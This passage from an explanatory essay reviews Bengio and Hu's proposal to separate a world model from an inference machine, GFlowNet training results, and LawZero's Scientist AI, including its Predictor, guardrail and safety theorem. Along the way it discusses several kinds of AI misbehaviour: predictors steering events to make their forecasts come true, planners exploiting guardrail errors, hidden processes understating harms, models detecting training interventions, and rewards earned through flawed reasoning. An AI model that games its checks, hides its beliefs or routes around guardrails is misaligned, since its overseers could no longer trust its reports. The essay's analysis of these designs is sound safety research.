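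Liu and colleagues instead estimated Z from the group of answers the model had just generated for the same question, much as Bartoldson and colleagues had done a year earlier. With this and other changes, such as limiting the effect of extreme answers, training was stable on both large models. The 235-billion-parameter model averaged 83.4 percent with GFlowRL, compared with 82.4 percent with GRPO and 81.3 percent before training. This one-point lead over GRPO is small, though it may understate GFlowRL's potential, because GFlowRL had only 30 training steps to GRPO's 100. To cope with long answers, FlowRL and GFlowRL also divide some terms in the loss by the answer's length, so their answers only approximately follow the proportions that the original theory guarantees.

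Training GFlowNets is hard on other kinds of problem too. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, call it "a major challenge" to reliably estimate how far a network is from its target, and propose a new way to do it. da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, say training is also held back because building each object from scratch takes many runs of the network, and much of that work repeats earlier attempts. Their method keeps a set of finished objects and repeatedly takes them partly apart and rebuilds them. This is a form of MCMC, which Bengio and Hu had rejected as a way to answer questions, but here it helps train the network that answers them instead.

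### The forecast about scaling

Bengio and Hu wrote that "further scaling is unlikely to resolve these reliability issues", meaning factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. Their evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize contest. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks, including one in which the model has to finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word. When asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Larger models had memorized the saying better, which interfered with following the instruction.

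Most of these trends did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance still fell with scale on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose on one. Bengio and Hu had argued that any inverse scaling should worry people who think larger models are *necessarily* more reliable. That is true, but it does not mean that larger models are unlikely to become more reliable, and the larger models did become more reliable on most of these tasks.

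A similar problem later appeared with longer reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one kind of task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question also included an irrelevant probability. Some models became more likely to try to use this probability when they reasoned for longer. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show that longer reasoning usually reduces accuracy.

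AI has progressed much further in mathematics than the post would have led readers to expect. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. AI developers reached this level without adopting the architecture Bengio and Hu proposed.

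The leading companies changed how they train models, adding the reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes. This makes the forecast hard to judge. If "further scaling" means larger networks trained only to predict text, nobody can say how far that would have got by 2026, because the companies stopped relying on it alone. If it includes the newer methods, the forecast was wrong about much of reasoning.

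The newer methods also have something in common with the proposal, since their training is close to Bengio's picture of a proof checker training an inference machine. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini all depend on reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer, and in programming from tests that run the code. A large network learns to produce answers that pass these checks. The checker is small, exact and separate from the network, and it can check as many attempts as the developer can generate.

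The resemblance has limits. A checker holds only a tiny part of the knowledge that a problem requires. The rest stays in the network's weights, mixed with its methods of inference. A program that compares final answers does not examine the reasoning, so a model can earn full reward for a correct answer reached by bad steps. These models also reason at length for each new question, whereas Bengio and Hu expected most of the searching to happen during training. Most importantly, people supplied the checkers. The success of this training is good evidence for learning from an external source of truth, but it does not show how to learn a trustworthy world model for subjects that have no such source.

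The forecast did better on factual questions, at least through 2025. That year, OpenAI published results for two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The newer model made far fewer errors, despite giving slightly fewer correct answers, because it was better at declining questions it would have got wrong. This fits Bengio and Hu's emphasis on uncertainty, but it also shows that developers can greatly improve how a single network handles uncertainty.

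### Do single networks form coherent world models?

Bengio and Hu suspected that a single network's implicit world model would be needlessly complicated, and an experiment with simulated planets gives this some support. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Newton's law of gravity is a compact explanation of such paths. But when the researchers trained the network further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. The formulas that best described these predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for the orbits without finding the law behind them.

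This is the failure Bengio and Hu described, in a case where the correct world model is known. But the network was small and learned only from orbits, so the result may not carry over to large language models, which are also trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. Anthropic's spider experiment shows that such models can represent an intermediate concept and use it correctly when researchers change it. This is evidence of some usable internal structure, but only for single facts and short chains of reasoning. A language model could pass many such tests and still have knowledge that is inconsistent between subjects, or that fails in unfamiliar situations as the orbit model's did.

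## What does the separation do for safety, and how did it become Scientist AI?

Bengio and Hu mention safety only in passing, warning that relying on a single model of the world can lead to confident but unsafe decisions. Within two months, Bengio had turned this remark into a proposal for powerful AI without goals. A part of a system that only explains the world needs no goals, and people can use its explanations to check what other systems propose to do.

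### Averaging over theories

Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, a blog post of May 2023 that cites the March one, describes two neural networks. The AI Scientist generates theories in proportion to P(theory | data), the probability that each deserves given the evidence. The AI Agent estimates P(answer | question, data), and learns only from the AI Scientist. In principle, its answers are an average over all the theories:

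P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Bengio considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI, because it has no goals and does not plan. He compared it to a pure physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. The AI Agent is so named because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers prove them safe. Where people want AI to act, he suggested rejecting any action whose average probability of major harm exceeds a small limit that people choose.

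Suppose two theories fit the data. Theory A has a weight of 0.9, and if it is true, an action has a 0.001 chance of causing harm. Theory B has a weight of 0.1, and if it is true, the chance is 0.5. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

With a limit of 0.01, the system blocks the action. A system that relied only on theory A, the more likely one, would allow it. Theory B would be enough to block it even with a weight of 0.02.

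If the weights are right, theory A is true nine times out of ten, and in those cases this caution blocks an action with a risk of only one in a thousand. The protection depends on finding theory B. If training misses it, as GFlowNet training can, the average falls to 0.001 and the action goes ahead. Networks are certain to converge on the right answers only in the limit of size and training time, though Bengio wrote that larger networks trained for longer are "guaranteed" to do so.

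A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. A hundred independent actions, each with a 0.009 probability of causing harm, would all pass, but together they would have about a 60 percent chance of causing harm at least once.

### From a world model to a Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, from February 2025, keeps the separation between a world model, which generates causal theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions. It calls the whole system Scientist AI. The paper adds the argument that losing control of an AI requires a combination of intelligence, goals, and affordances, which are ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only give probabilities.

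The 2025 paper also shows why the two parts cannot be fully independent. To judge a theory, the system has to calculate how probable the theory makes the data, which is often hard enough to require the inference machine. A theory that needs too much computation will therefore seem to fit the data badly. Quantum physics could in principle explain a large molecule, but the system would come to favor the approximations of chemistry because they are easier to compute. The contents of the world model thus depend partly on how good the inference machine is. This complicates the 2023 proposal, in which a small body of knowledge stays the same while the inference machine grows.

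In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), came out in July 2026 and divides the work differently, between a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that may help.

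Suppose the question is whether a road will be wet at noon. The Explainer might generate the statement "It rained overnight", to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.8. The Predictor then estimates the probability of a wet road at noon as 0.5 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not. The overall probability of a wet road is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A real system would consider many such statements and approximate the sum by sampling. The Predictor can also estimate the probability directly, which is faster but less reliable.

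The Explainer searches for explanations, as the inference machine did in the 2023 proposal. Bengio and colleagues call it "a learned amortized proposal model" and compare its proposals to chains of thought, citing Hu, Jain and colleagues, who used GFlowNet methods to train a language model to reason. The Predictor, not the Explainer, judges whether these proposals are true, much as the world model scored answers in the original proposal.

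But the Predictor also answers the questions, so a single large network now both holds the knowledge and does much of the inference. Bengio and Hu had called this combination an "Achilles' heel" of language models. The 2026 design has no separate, compact store of knowledge. It favors compactness only through the training target, which gives more weight to theories with short descriptions. It is still unclear whether a large network trained toward that target would end up with compact knowledge, and Bengio and Hu raised much the same doubt about language models in their 2023 post.

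The change makes the system easier to build. In a May 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers could reuse the network designs and raw data behind today's leading models, but would change the training objective and how they present the data.

### Claims, facts and consequences

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to explain what people write without imitating it, so that it does not pick up their lies or their wish to survive. Contextualization therefore sorts the data before training. Direct measurements, proven theorems and computer program outputs enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a communication act, a record of what a source said and when. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes the true statement "The Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth is flat".

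Whenever the Predictor has to account for such a record, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the possible causes. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and a source would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The record then raises the claim's probability to 0.75. If the source would be equally likely to make the claim either way, the probability stays at 0.5. The Predictor can therefore learn from unreliable text, as long as it learns how reliable each source is. Users can then ask whether something is true, and not just what a person would say about it.

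This depends on two assumptions for which Bengio and colleagues give only informal arguments. One is that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people write will mostly involve facts about the world. The other is that the Predictor will interpret factual statements correctly even on subjects where the data contain almost only claims, such as people's motives. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, contradictions, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

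The other main safeguard is consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts would have a similar incentive to steer events. The Predictor instead learns only from a fixed set of past data. Developers may add later observations for a new training run, but they may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened when people used them. This rule is demanding for a business, since keeping whichever version customers liked best would break it.

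The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when queried, and the guardrail relies on this. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance. Before releasing that number, the surrounding code queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the answer is released and if nothing is released. The probability of harm with release is 30 percent, which is far too high, so the code withholds the prediction from the user.

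Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts about as much as a rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, so the guardrail responds strongly when a rare disaster becomes more likely. This approach also assumes that silence is the safe choice. That assumption suits the toxin question but not a medical emergency, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

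### What the safety bound proves

A dangerous Predictor, in the 2026 paper, is one that raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with its guardrail in place. The main theorem limits the probability that training has produced one at any given step:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- R_shell describes networks before training. Sort all the networks that random initialization could produce into groups with about the same loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group.
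- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group.

If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, and the hard part is showing that the two numbers are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If each error had a probability of 1 percent and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20000. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a network for causing harm, so it should not favour dangerous networks.

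The chatbot calculation is much too reassuring because it treats a neural network's errors as independent, when they often have a common cause. If a network has wrongly learned that a certain kind of manipulative reply is harmless, it may make the same mistake in all 10,000 judgements, and the probability of that could be much closer to 1 percent than to 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The theorem would still hold if errors were shared, since R_shell includes dangerous networks of every kind, but R_shell might not be small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Experiments that turned up many dangerous networks could show that R_shell is too large, but experiments alone could not show that it is small enough.

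The theorem also measures danger by the ideal probabilities given the data, so it omits hazards that the data don't reveal. Even a Predictor that gave those ideal probabilities would be safe only if approving answers one at a time kept the total risk low, which developers would have to check for each use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists further exclusions: deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

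### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical. It sets out what contextualization must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves the problem of approximating the ideal probabilities efficiently to future work. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that quickly training a rough early version was "exactly the plan". He described training models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and fine-tuning existing models. The safety theorem applies only to training from scratch, which for a leading model would cost far more than LawZero can afford. Bengio hopes that smaller experiments will show gains in honesty and persuade companies or governments to pay for the full version.

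In November 2026, Be Giant still described the honest AI as under construction. Late that month, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, on whether language models can detect when researchers have blanked out part of their internal activity or added noise to it. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers use similar disturbances in training, and a model might learn to recognize them. However, the paper does not test the Predictor.

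### Objections to the safety case

An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and report the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and proposes a guardrail against it. By May 2026 Bengio had made the conversion part of his plan. He told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized non-agentic systems when presenting the idea, and that after the guardrail he wants to build an agentic Scientist AI. It would choose actions by asking the Predictor how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

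A planner searching for effective actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, a planner that considers a million harmful actions will find about a hundred that pass. Bengio proposes using the same network to plan and to judge harm, and training it not to exploit uncertain harm estimates when planning. This should help if the harm estimates are uncertain where they are wrong. Bengio also says that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantee extends to the agentic version, but the July paper does not include the proof.

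A system that never acts may also struggle to learn causes. Bengio wrote in 2023 that many causal theories fit even an infinite dataset unless it includes experiments on every variable that matters. He replied that the system can learn from experiments other people have done, remain uncertain where there are none, and help choose new ones. In the earlier example, an experiment for which theories A and B predict the same result would provide no information about which is true. An experiment that identified the true theory with certainty would provide 0.47 bits on average, given their weights of 0.9 and 0.1. People, or an agent with a guardrail, could then carry out the chosen experiment. This works in principle, but it requires something outside the safe core to act. Learning this way may also be slower than trial and error, and Bengio and colleagues say their analysis would not cover a Predictor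 trained on feedback from its own actions.

Some statements in ordinary language also probably have no single correct probability. Contextualization can turn "Red is the best color" into a statement about who prefers red, but vagueness is harder to remove. Suppose "This drug is safe" could mean that it does not kill anyone, with a probability of 0.99, or that it has no side effects, with a probability of 0.3. If both readings are equally likely, the average is 0.645, which is wrong for both. Bengio sees an advantage here for the guardrail, because an ambiguous description of harm produces a less certain answer and the system will probably reject the action. But the number would mislead a scientist who wants to know about the drug, unless the system also explains the two readings. The probabilities also depend on the prior. The mathematics gives one answer for each prior, but people still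 have to choose the prior, and the 2025 paper leaves open which language to use for measuring how short a theory is.

A model's stated beliefs may also differ from the ones that drive its behaviour, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements contribute to the final answer, and that an explanation with inconsistent probabilities increases the training loss. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because the network may contain beliefs it cannot express in words. A hidden process could also produce coherent explanations while underestimating certain harms. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very improbable, but their argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

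Developers would also lose the interpretability gained by separation if they took the shortcut of copying a language model's behaviour into GFlowNet actors (networks that choose actions), as the AI safety writer Roman Leventov has pointed out. The actors would reproduce the language model's choices without necessarily having reasons that people could inspect.
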